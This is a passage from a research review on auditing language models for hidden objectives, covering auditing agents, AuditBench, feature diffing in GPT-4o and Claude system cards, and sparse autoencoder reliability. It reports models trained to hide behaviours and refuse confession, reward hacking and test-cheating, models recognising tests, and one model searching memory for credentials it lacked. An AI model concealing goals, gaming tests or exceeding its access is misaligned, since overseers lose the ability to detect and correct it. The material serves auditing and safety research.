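Even a successful steering experiment could reflect a general tendency to act on whatever the documents described. The method of Højmark and colleagues could test whether the model has the objective of getting high reward-model scores. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of the replicated model on documents about a new, harmless convention, such as ending answers with a proverb. One set of documents would describe the convention as something reward models score highly and users dislike, and the other would describe the opposite. If the model pursues high scores, the first copy should use proverbs more than the second, and ablating a feature for that objective should shrink the difference. If the copies behaved alike although both had learned the new claims, the model would probably have no general objective for feature 30277 to represent.

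## Whether features help an auditor find a hidden objective

The researchers who picked out feature 30277 had a list of the model's biases. An auditor usually has no such list and may face thousands of features without knowing which one matters. Features help that auditor only if adding them to the other tools makes the right answer more likely. Measuring this takes many investigations of the same model, some with features and some without. Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can repeat it without remembering earlier attempts.

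### An investigator with many tools

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an investigator of this kind in July 2025. The agent could talk to the target model, search its training data and examine its features. The target was the original model trained for reward-model sycophancy, which human teams had already investigated. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in a further investigation. This raised the success rate to 42%.

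According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes, also titled *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the combining agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. If each report had a 13% chance of being right, about 75% of sets of ten would contain at least one right answer. The combining agent therefore seems to have missed or rejected many right answers, unless the reports came from less successful runs.

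Anthropic describes interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training texts by their meaning, as key to winning, but its summary gives no separate success rate for each. According to Boyer's notes, an agent seemed to need at least one of the two, and the best rate of finding the root cause was 44%. Features may therefore be able to replace data search, which is a weaker claim than that they help an auditor who can already search the data.

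In Anthropic's main example, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the target model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it. This is a sensible way to use a feature because the agent tested the hypothesis instead of trusting the feature's label. But bottled water is only one of the model's biases, and finding it doesn't explain why the model has the others.

Agents can also find this bias without features. In one run, whose transcript Anthropic published, the agent used conversation and data search but no feature tools. It also noticed the bottled water, and at turn 30 it suspected a commercial bias from reward-model training. At turn 126 it found the fictional Oxford study in the training data. It then continued for about 650 turns, listed 139 behaviours, and concluded that the training data contained fabricated material on many subjects, partly because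 the odd habits also appeared in conversations about sewing and beekeeping, which no study of reward models would cover. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned habits such as adding atomic numbers and applied them to new subjects. In its final report, the agent discussed the fictional study at length but never stated that the model was trying to please reward models.

Whether such a report counts as a success depends on the grading. According to Boyer, the root cause that agents had to find was synthetic documents in the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later repeated the game in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a modified version of the 2025 grading instructions. They counted a report as a win if it showed that the model knew its biases had been documented, for example by naming the Oxford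 study or finding training data that described the biases. An auditor can meet that standard without showing that the model pursues high scores in general. They also found that the 2025 grader gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals instead of its training data, so the original comparison may have understated what features contributed.

### A dictionary that had not seen the documents

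Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the 2025 agents could win using features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about reward-model bias.

A likely reason is that an autoencoder learns features for concepts that occur often in its training data. If thousands of documents describe biases in reward models, it can learn a feature for that subject, and the texts that activate the feature will include those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that using such an autoencoder is just a complicated way to search the data. A developer auditing its own model could reasonably train an autoencoder on that model's data, so the agents' success isn't an artefact. But that success depends on training data that describe the objective in words, and there may be no such text when a policy acquires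 a goal through reinforcement learning.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the harder case on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same 52 biases. They trained the dictionary only on general data and used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it did not know about the original game. Adding features did not reliably raise its success rate, whichever combination of other tools it had. The features revealed individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

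Agents did better with a different interpretability tool, the natural language autoencoder. It uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to try to reconstruct the activation from that description. Agents with this tool could find the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of this behavior as a known reward-model bias.

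The target may therefore have represented a connection that the sparse features missed. However, the model that wrote the descriptions began as a copy of the target, so its initial weights contained implicit knowledge of the documents the target had learned from, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The connection may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. The description is a useful lead for an auditor either way, but weaker evidence of what the activation contained.

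The agents' assumptions also affected their success. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents expected misalignment to come from later training, so they mainly searched the data from that stage when they could. When they had only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

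### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing a tool on one model can't show how useful it is in general. *AuditBench*, released in February 2026 and later revised, compares tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning on answers that revealed nothing or Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. These combinations produced 56 models.

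In the first version of *AuditBench*, KTO training against confession cut the share of test prompts on which models confessed from about 51% to about 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% for models trained on conversations. The researchers later found that some KTO examples had also taught models to write the user's next message. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rates below come from the revised version.

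The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten predictions, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Each of the 13 tool configurations was run 16 times per target model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

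| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with many generated inputs | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated inputs | 53.2 |
| Prefilling the start of the answer, with many generated inputs | 51.6 |
| The same three methods, with inputs written by the investigator | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries from an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9 |
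| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools don't use the model's activations. An auxiliary language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, the target responds to all of them, and the investigator reads the results. The same methods didn't help when the investigator had to write each input itself.

Sparse features gave little benefit on any type of target. The revised paper shows their overall success rate only in a chart, but its text gives averages for the five tools that use the model's internals, one of which is sparse features. On models trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The strongest were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations, and a form of steering intended to elicit confessions. On models trained with KTO, the five tools lowered the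 success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Features did help with one model, which had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without additional tools and in 8 of 16 with features. The feature labels concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. They led the investigator to ask about AI policy, which it had rarely done otherwise, until the bias became clear.

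The example is still weak evidence that features are useful in general. The researchers had used this model and 11 others to choose the settings of their tools, including a filter for the features, and they selected it as a case study from 56 models. Other tools did better on it. Activation oracles succeeded 14 times, and text completion and prefilling with generated inputs succeeded 15 times each. A gain of 7 runs on one model raises the average for the 14 models trained in the same way by only about three percentage points, so features could still provide little benefit overall.

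### From evidence to an answer

A tool may produce evidence that would point someone who knows the answer towards the hidden behaviour, yet not help an agent discover it. *AuditBench* calls this the "tool-to-agent gap" and gives three reasons for it.

One is that agents underuse tools. The investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without generated inputs. This probably matters less for features, because the feature tool takes no skill to use. The investigator calls it once and gets a list.

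Noise is a more serious problem for features. Anthropic researchers noted in June 2026 that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many related to syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety. *AuditBench* filters out many of these, but the investigator still has to decide which remaining labels matter. Misleading evidence can also take time away from useful questions. When the investigator read summaries from the red-teaming agent, it questioned the target about a third as often as without them. In half of those runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own.

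The remaining reason is that recognising evidence of a known behaviour is easier than inferring the behaviour from the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Its features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This feature is relevant to someone who knows about the cheating, but it would be unsurprising in a model that didn't cheat. The investigator asked general questions about coding and puzzles and did not discover the cheating.

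The researchers also tested the tools without an investigator. One language model predicted the behaviour from a tool's output, and another, which knew the behaviour, judged whether the output was strong evidence for it. For sparse features, these tests used only the question "What is your goal?", while the investigator received features from 50 prompts. Any difference between the two results could therefore come from the prompts as well as from the investigator's reasoning. The best measurements of underuse and distraction also come from tools that don't use activations. For sparse features, the programming example suggests a gap but doesn't show its size.

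### Why the results differ

Anthropic's 2025 study makes features look much more useful than *AuditBench* does. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | *AuditBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary's training data | Included the target's documents when agents won using features | General data only | Chats collected for the ordinary Llama |
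| Access to the target's training data | In some configurations | In some configurations | None |
| What the investigator had to find | The root cause of many biases | The root cause of many biases | One behaviour, with ten guesses |
| Benefit of sparse features | Agents could win with them | No reliable benefit | Little benefit |

The most convincing explanation is the dictionary's training data. Features helped when the dictionary had been trained on the documents describing the biases, and did not help on the same kind of target when it had not. *AuditBench* used the Goodfire dictionary for the ordinary Llama, and that dictionary's training data did not include the planted behaviours either. Still, an ordinary dictionary may well have suitable features for a common subject like AI regulation, and is less likely to have one for an invented study of reward-model biases unless it was trained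 on that study.

An investigator's success also depends on which texts are used to read the features. The *AuditBench* tool always uses the same 50 general prompts and takes no instructions from the investigator. If a model behaves oddly only when a user claims to work at Anthropic, prompts that never mention Anthropic may not activate the relevant features. No tool that used the model's internals helped find that behaviour, but having the target model write users' messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. Boyer reports that in Anthropic's 2025 game, the agents were far less successful when the interpretability tools used the pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data together. This was probably because the added data hid the few revealing documents among many ordinary ones.

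A more capable investigator might use features better. Boyer reports that each run of the 2025 agent took three to eight hours, so it probably had far more opportunity to follow up on leads than Claude Haiku 4.5 did with 25,000 tokens. *AuditBench* also predicts that the choice of tool design will matter less as agents improve. But Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, did not benefit reliably from a dictionary trained on general data, and better reasoning can't recover a connection that the features don't contain.

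Some targets also leave little room for a tool to help. The *AuditBench* investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs by conversation alone, so features could hardly improve on that. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, average success was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The success of the best tool, text completion with generated inputs, depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It succeeded in 83–87% of runs on models trained on documents, but the implied rate on models trained on conversations is only about 31%.

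### From planted habits to learned goals

*AuditBench* is a better guide than a single auditing game to how tools perform across different targets, but it is less informative about how well they find what a policy learned to pursue through reinforcement learning. Its models learned their behaviours through training on conversations or documents, and KTO was used only to make them harder to question. Even the model that cheats on programming tests learned to do so from examples or descriptions of cheating, not from being rewarded for it.

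Planted behaviours could be easier to find than those that emerge from broader training. *AuditBench* notes that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while behaviours that emerge from broader training may leave more diffuse traces. The narrow change may explain why features about regulation were prominent even on general prompts. If a policy instead learned to satisfy its grader across thousands of unrelated tasks, its features might share no subject that a label could describe.

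Anthropic's target is closer to such a policy because its training included reinforcement learning and its many biases have a common explanation. But its developers first gave it documents stating that explanation, and the most successful investigations often found those documents or descriptions based on them. The 2025 researchers also refined and tested their agent on the same game, so its success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar target. Neither study tests whether features can reveal a goal that a policy developed from rewards alone.

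The *AuditBench* results also don't show that sparse features are useless to an auditor, because they cover only one dictionary at layer 50, with existing labels and a fixed set of prompts. The tool ranks features by their strength in the trained model, not by how much they changed. And it doesn't let the investigator see which features become active when the target does something odd, the method the researchers used to connect feature 30277 to several different biases.

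A fairer test would let the investigator choose the texts and would provide feature labels based on the trained model's own activations. It would also include runs in which the investigator receives the feature list of another model in the benchmark. If those runs succeeded just as often, the benefit would come from having more ideas to try, not from information about the target model.

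## Comparing features before and after training in large production models

The feature tool in *AuditBench* examines only the trained model, but a developer that has kept earlier versions can rank features by how much training changed them. OpenAI and Anthropic have done this with large commercial models, and Anthropic includes such comparisons in some of the system cards it publishes with new models.

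### How the comparison works

Researchers call the method model diffing. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe it in four steps:

1. Run the same prompts through the model before and after training, and encode both sets of activations with one dictionary.
2. Average each feature's strength over all tokens and prompts, and rank the features by the increase.
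3. Steer the highest-ranked features. Strengthening one in the original model should produce the new behaviour, and weakening it in the trained model should reduce that behaviour.
4. Label the features that pass by reading the texts that activate them.

For feature *i*, the increase is

$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

The dictionary has to fit both versions of the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, an earlier Anthropic method, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the dictionary as well as the model and looked at which features changed. Wang and colleagues kept their dictionary fixed, which they expected to work because their fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that longer training may need other tools, such as crosscoders.

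A feature can also rise because of the topic of the training data. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice may strengthen medical features that are unrelated to the advice being bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by training a second copy on good advice from the same field and comparing the two copies. If a medical feature rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in both, the difference between the copies is zero. If a sarcasm feature rises from 0.1 to 0.6 only in the copy trained on bad advice, the difference is 0.5. Training a second copy takes little compute for a small fine-tuning run but would take a very large amount for the full training of a commercial model.

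### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or incorrect advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on incorrect car advice told them to rob a bank. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

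The dictionary had about 2.1 million features and came from the base model's middle layer. Wang and colleagues measured how much each feature's activation increased in nine misaligned copies on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest average increases. They strengthened each feature in the original GPT-4o, then tuned the steering strength for the 40 most effective, allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent. Ten features produced the most misalignment. The table describes five of them, numbered by the size of their increase.

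| Feature | Texts that activate it most |
|---|---|
| 10: toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters |
| 89: sarcastic advice | Long satirical passages of bad advice |
| 31: sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic reported speech |
| 55: sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |
| 249: understatement | Stories that play down something significant |

Feature 10 had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The reduction is the better evidence because Wang and colleagues had chosen the ten features for their effect on the original model. The steering step was also necessary, since nine features rose more than feature 10 but none made the final list.

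Wang and colleagues call feature 10 a persona because it responds to a type of character. Among jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), it is most active on those that ask the model to play a role. But the toxic persona doesn't fully describe the misaligned copies. Strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening feature 31 did cause factual errors. No single feature reproduced any copy's mix of bad behaviours.

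*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) distinguishes a cause that existed before the harmful training from a description derived from an already misaligned model. Feature 10 falls between the two, because its dictionary predates the misaligned copies but Wang and colleagues picked the feature after examining them. The 2026 paper instead extracts its persona directions before training any misaligned model, and adds matched random controls for its interventions. It also tests persona separately from style. Earlier work on activations had found the two entangled, which is a reasonable concern here because six of the ten features relate to sarcasm in some way.

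### Feature 10 as a warning sign

Feature 10 became substantially more active in copies trained on data that was only 5% bad, though these copies still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared only once the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues suggest using the feature as an early warning. It may be better at detecting bad training data than misaligned models, because a threshold low enough to detect 5% bad data would also flag models that pass the test.

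An auditor who watched only feature 10 would also have missed some misaligned behavior. Some copies fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data gave misaligned answers, along with many incoherent ones, but feature 10 was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment.

Another copy of GPT-4o learned from examples to cheat on programming tests. It also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but feature 10 was more active in it than in a copy trained on honest solutions. The cheating copy also more often claimed to have answers that required tools it lacked, removed safety checks, and invented facts. Comparing features on prompts for these three behaviours revealed a feature for deception and another for descriptions of crimes. Strengthening either feature in the original GPT-4o increased all three behaviours.

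That copy learned to cheat by imitation. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with graders that rewarded incorrect answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a set of written examples, so they suggest that training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. Their evidence for personas in these models comes from the models' written reasoning, which sometimes mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". The evidence that features control misalignment is therefore much stronger for models trained on examples than for policies trained on a reward.

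Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was fairly easy because they already knew the behaviour and could measure it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so an auditor reading the labels could have found them. The auditor would still need to know which behaviour to measure to confirm that these features cause misalignment.

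### Signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares features in an early post-training version of the model with those in the final model, without starting from one known behaviour. Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The researchers trained a dictionary on a version saved during this stage and checked that it worked about as well on other versions. Features barely changed on ordinary documents, and most of the large changes on ordinary chats concerned formatting.

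On tests of misalignment, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. "Fake or suspicious content" rose most on honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. "Machine-generated text" rose most on a set of blackmail scenarios. Anthropic ranks the increases and charts four of the features, but gives no figures for their size. For the honeypots, the researchers measured features on the prompts alone. The final model said it was being tested in over 80% of its answers, so features measured on those answers might have reflected only these statements.

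The researchers then suppressed 14 directions in the final model, one at a time. Four were features whose activation had risen, six were other features that seemed relevant, and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real.

| Test | Answers that mentioned being tested, before suppression | Misaligned actions before suppression | Highest rate of misaligned actions after suppression |
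|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing ten random features at the same strength caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so the increase to 8–9% is unlikely to come from disturbance alone. That was the highest rate among the 14 features and prompt-pair directions, most of which produced rates between 1% and 5% or no misaligned actions. It was still below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of roughly 11%. The research-sabotage result is weak because a few percent of 50 prompts is only one or a few answers.

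It is less clear what the "fake or suspicious content" feature represents. It also makes words such as "fraud" more likely, and some honeypots invite the model to falsify records. The feature could therefore make the model more careful about fraud whether or not the model recognises a test. Anthropic thinks its directions are unlikely to mix awareness of testing with ethics, partly because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour. This argument is convincing for the directions derived from those prompts, but less convincing for this feature.

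The researchers also sampled ten answers to each honeypot from the early version without suppressing anything. The four features that had risen predicted which answers would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. The model often said that it recognised tests, so features were not needed to discover this. They were more useful for showing that this recognition might affect behaviour even when the model did not mention it. In its later card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

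### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar comparison with less alarming results. Features for science-fiction AIs became less active on misalignment tests, and features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests. A feature for spiritual content became more active on many kinds of test, which is hard to connect with any particular aim. Anthropic doesn't give the size of these changes. It also doesn't report steering these features, so the results are only correlational.

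The feature for scepticism of supernatural claims also became more active on transcripts of sycophancy tests. This fits the intended training, but a simpler explanation is that a less sycophantic model writes more sceptical answers, and the feature would be more active on those answers even if it had no part in producing them.

Anthropic had more trouble explaining the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers took transcripts of misaligned actions, cut them off just before the action, and had the pretrained and post-trained models continue them. Cheating on tasks and taking unrequested actions became more common after post-training. But Anthropic found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activity changed and the effect of steering it. That effect also often changed during training.

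A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a feature's contribution to a behaviour is its strength *z* times its effect *g*, and training changes these to *z′* and *g′*. The contribution then changes by

$$g'z' - gz = g(z'-z) + (g'-g)z'$$

Ranking features by how much their strength increases measures only *z′* − *z*. If a feature's strength rises from 1 to 2 while its effect per unit of strength changes from +0.5 to −0.5, the behaviour falls by 1.5. A researcher who assumes a constant effect would predict an increase of 0.5.

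Steering in only one direction can mislead too. In one transcript, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and searched a running program's memory for them. Weakening a feature for unsafe code made the model use ordinary methods instead. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. For some of the misaligned behaviours, the researchers found a more useful explanation when they searched the training data for key phrases and found examples that had reinforced very similar actions.

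Anthropic also used features to monitor Mythos Preview during reinforcement learning. The researchers chose features related to concerns such as reward hacking and deception, then flagged transcripts where any of them was unusually active. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. The model's commands are clearer evidence about whether the policy seeks reward than the feature's label is. The feature was mainly useful for finding this transcript among many others.

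### Comparing a model with a reference panel

An auditor without an earlier version of a model can compare it with other models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary of 65,536 features on the activations of four models reading the same text. For a new model, they keep this dictionary fixed and fit only a linear decoder **D**, which predicts the model's activations **h** from the panel's feature strengths **z**. What the decoder misses is

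$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$$

They then train a second autoencoder on **r** to look for features that the panel does not explain.

Wu and Che tested the method by planting three objectives in separate copies of a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting an invented dessert, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. With this method, a feature for the planted objective ranked first on both models. On Mistral, the best related feature ranked twelfth with an ordinary autoencoder and ninth with a crosscoder. Suppressing the top six directions reduced the share of answers expressing the objective from 100% to zero.

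These objectives appeared in every answer to the relevant prompts, so an auditor could have discovered them by reading a few answers. Wu and Che also ranked features by comparing those answers with ordinary ones, which required knowing which prompts to use. In the suppression test, ordinary answers expressed the objective at a rate of zero both before and after suppression, so that rate cannot show whether suppression damaged them. Wu and Che acknowledge that suppression can make answers generic.

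The remainder **r** also contains much more than a model's unusual features. On ordinary text, the panel left unexplained 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's. Some of that is surely ordinary processing that a linear decoder cannot predict from other models. The method also cannot detect a trait that all the panel's models share. If every developer's training taught models to please graders, this method would not flag that tendency, but a comparison with an earlier version of the same model might.

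### What a raised feature describes

If a feature is more active after training, the model represents something more strongly on the texts that researchers chose. Feature 10 probably represents a character, but a character can give harmful advice without pursuing any particular outcome. The features for fake content may represent either a suspicion that a scenario is a test or the topic of fraud, and models with quite different objectives could represent either one.

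For example, one policy might behave well in tests because it is optimizing for a high score, while another might do so because a suspicious scenario triggers ethical reasoning. Both would represent tests more strongly after training, and both might misbehave more when researchers suppressed that representation. Anthropic favours the second explanation for Sonnet 4.5 and found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed. Scenarios that look artificial but clearly reward misconduct would distinguish the two explanations better, because only the first policy should misbehave in them.

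Outsiders usually can't run such comparisons on commercial models because they would need the activations of both versions. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-4o or Claude, so outsiders have to rely on the features, examples and labels that the companies publish. Independent comparisons are possible with open models when developers release the versions from before and after a stage of training. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, for example, compares the stages of a replicated model.

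## How reliable the features and their labels are

Anyone who reads a published list of features has to trust both the dictionary and the labels. Suppose a developer has such a list for a reward model that scores answers to everyday questions. It could mislead the developer in three ways:

- The dictionary may lack a concept that the model uses. The reward model penalizes wrong medicine doses, but these were so rare in the dictionary's training text that no feature represents them. The penalty is then part of the unexplained remainder.
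- A label may be wrong or too narrow. A feature labelled "advice to see a doctor" may also be active on advice to see a lawyer or call a plumber, so the model really rewards sending users elsewhere.
- A label may be right although the model doesn't use the feature to decide. A feature labelled "written in French" is equally active on both answers to a French question, so it never affects which one wins.

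Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders for all three problems, mostly on ordinary language models.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model, so nobody can count the ones a dictionary misses. For this reason, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made artificial activations from known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them in each example. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

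When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true features; one recovered 3 out of 3,200. In a more realistic test, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

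Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains a given concept, particularly a rare one. This matters for reward models because a policy can learn to exploit a preference that rarely affected the training comparisons. The test may overstate the problem, though, because it assumes 32 times as many concepts as dimensions. If Cammarata is right that networks are much less crowded than researchers had thought, real dictionaries may miss fewer concepts.

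The features in a dictionary also depend on chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites earlier work in which only about 30% of features recurred when researchers retrained the same autoencoder from a different random start. The absence of a flattery feature from one dictionary is therefore weak evidence about whether the reward model rewards flattery. A finding is more reliable if it recurs in several dictionaries.

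### Certifying what the features preserve

Researchers can also measure how much a dictionary leaves out by its effect on the model's output. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the predictions. They derive a bound on the original model's expected loss:

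$$R(M) \le R(S) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta$$

*R(M)* is the original model's loss on new text. *R(S)* is the loss with activations reconstructed from only the features that appeared in a calibration sample. *ε* is the average change in loss from reconstruction, *η* is the share of new texts that need a feature outside the sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The full certificate adds margins for estimating these quantities from limited data. It counts as informative if its bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

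For Llama-3-8B, uniform guessing has a loss of 17.0 bits per token and the original model has a loss of 5.3. The table gives results for five of the eight layers tested.

| Layer | Loss with reconstructed activations (bits) | Most likely next token unchanged | Informative certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | No |
| 12 | 12.1 | 15% | No |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | No |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | Yes |
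| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | Yes |

More data would not have helped layers 4 to 16 pass, because their bounds would stay above 17.0 bits even with unlimited samples. The threshold is lenient, though, since layer 20 passes even though reconstruction changes the most likely next token 64% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also note that the certificate concerns predictions, not what individual features mean or cause.

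They found that the layers differed because reconstructions were less accurate in early layers and the next few layers amplified the errors. The difference was much smaller in GPT-2 Small, so the pattern isn't universal. They kept the 64 strongest features for every dictionary, even those not trained that way, which may have made some reconstructions worse.

These tests used ordinary language models, but a similar check would be simpler for a reward model. A researcher could replace the activations with their reconstruction and count how many preference pairs change order. If 60 of 2,000 randomly chosen pairs do, the observed rate is 3%. The same kind of statistical bound then gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below

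$$0.03 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 2000}} \approx 0.057$$

The features would then preserve at least 94% of the model's choices. They could still have the wrong labels.

A feature list built from a small dataset may miss features needed for new texts. After 280,000 tokens of calibration text for Llama's layer 30, about 25% of new texts still needed a feature that had not appeared. After 2.2 million tokens, the share was 0.3%.

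### Labels that are wrong or too narrow

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) studied 113 classification datasets and found some features that were clearly mislabelled. One feature picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but GPT-4o had labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, and was not active at all on the French phrase for "living room".

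The second label is accurate for English but broader than the feature. In a reward model, a label that is too broad could hide a safety gap. For example, a developer who sees a large negative weight on a feature labelled "insults" might conclude that the model penalizes insults in any language, even though the feature responds only to English ones.

The usual way to grade labels would not reliably catch these mistakes. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a label from up to 15 passages, then use it to predict which of 100 new passages activated the feature. Half did, and the other half were random text that did not. The labels for an ordinary autoencoder were 90% accurate. But random text seldom shares a feature's subject, so a label can score well just by naming the right subject.

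Šekrst and Geld (2026) also point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this kind of test can't distinguish what a feature responds to from something that usually accompanies it. SARM's "Ethical considerations" feature would be an example if it responds to offers of further help.

A harder test of a label is to write new text from it and check whether the text activates the feature. Tigges and colleagues did this for neurons, and the text written from their descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Passing this test still doesn't show that a label is complete. Text written to fit "Ethical considerations" might also include a friendly closing, which could itself activate the feature, so the writer has to vary the two separately.

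An accurate label for what activates a unit can also miss what the unit adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" in response to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

### Random directions as a control

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether ordinary quality measures can distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a Gemma 2 model and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random decoder directions, so training could change when a feature was active but not what it added to the reconstruction. The second had fixed random encoder directions, so training could change a feature's activation threshold and what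 it added to the reconstruction, but not the direction it responded to. The third let the decoder directions move, but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The third version came close to the ordinary autoencoder on every measure. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its labels were 88% accurate, compared with 90%. It also did as well or better on causal editing, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, an edit should change the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its output for the language Parisians speak as French.

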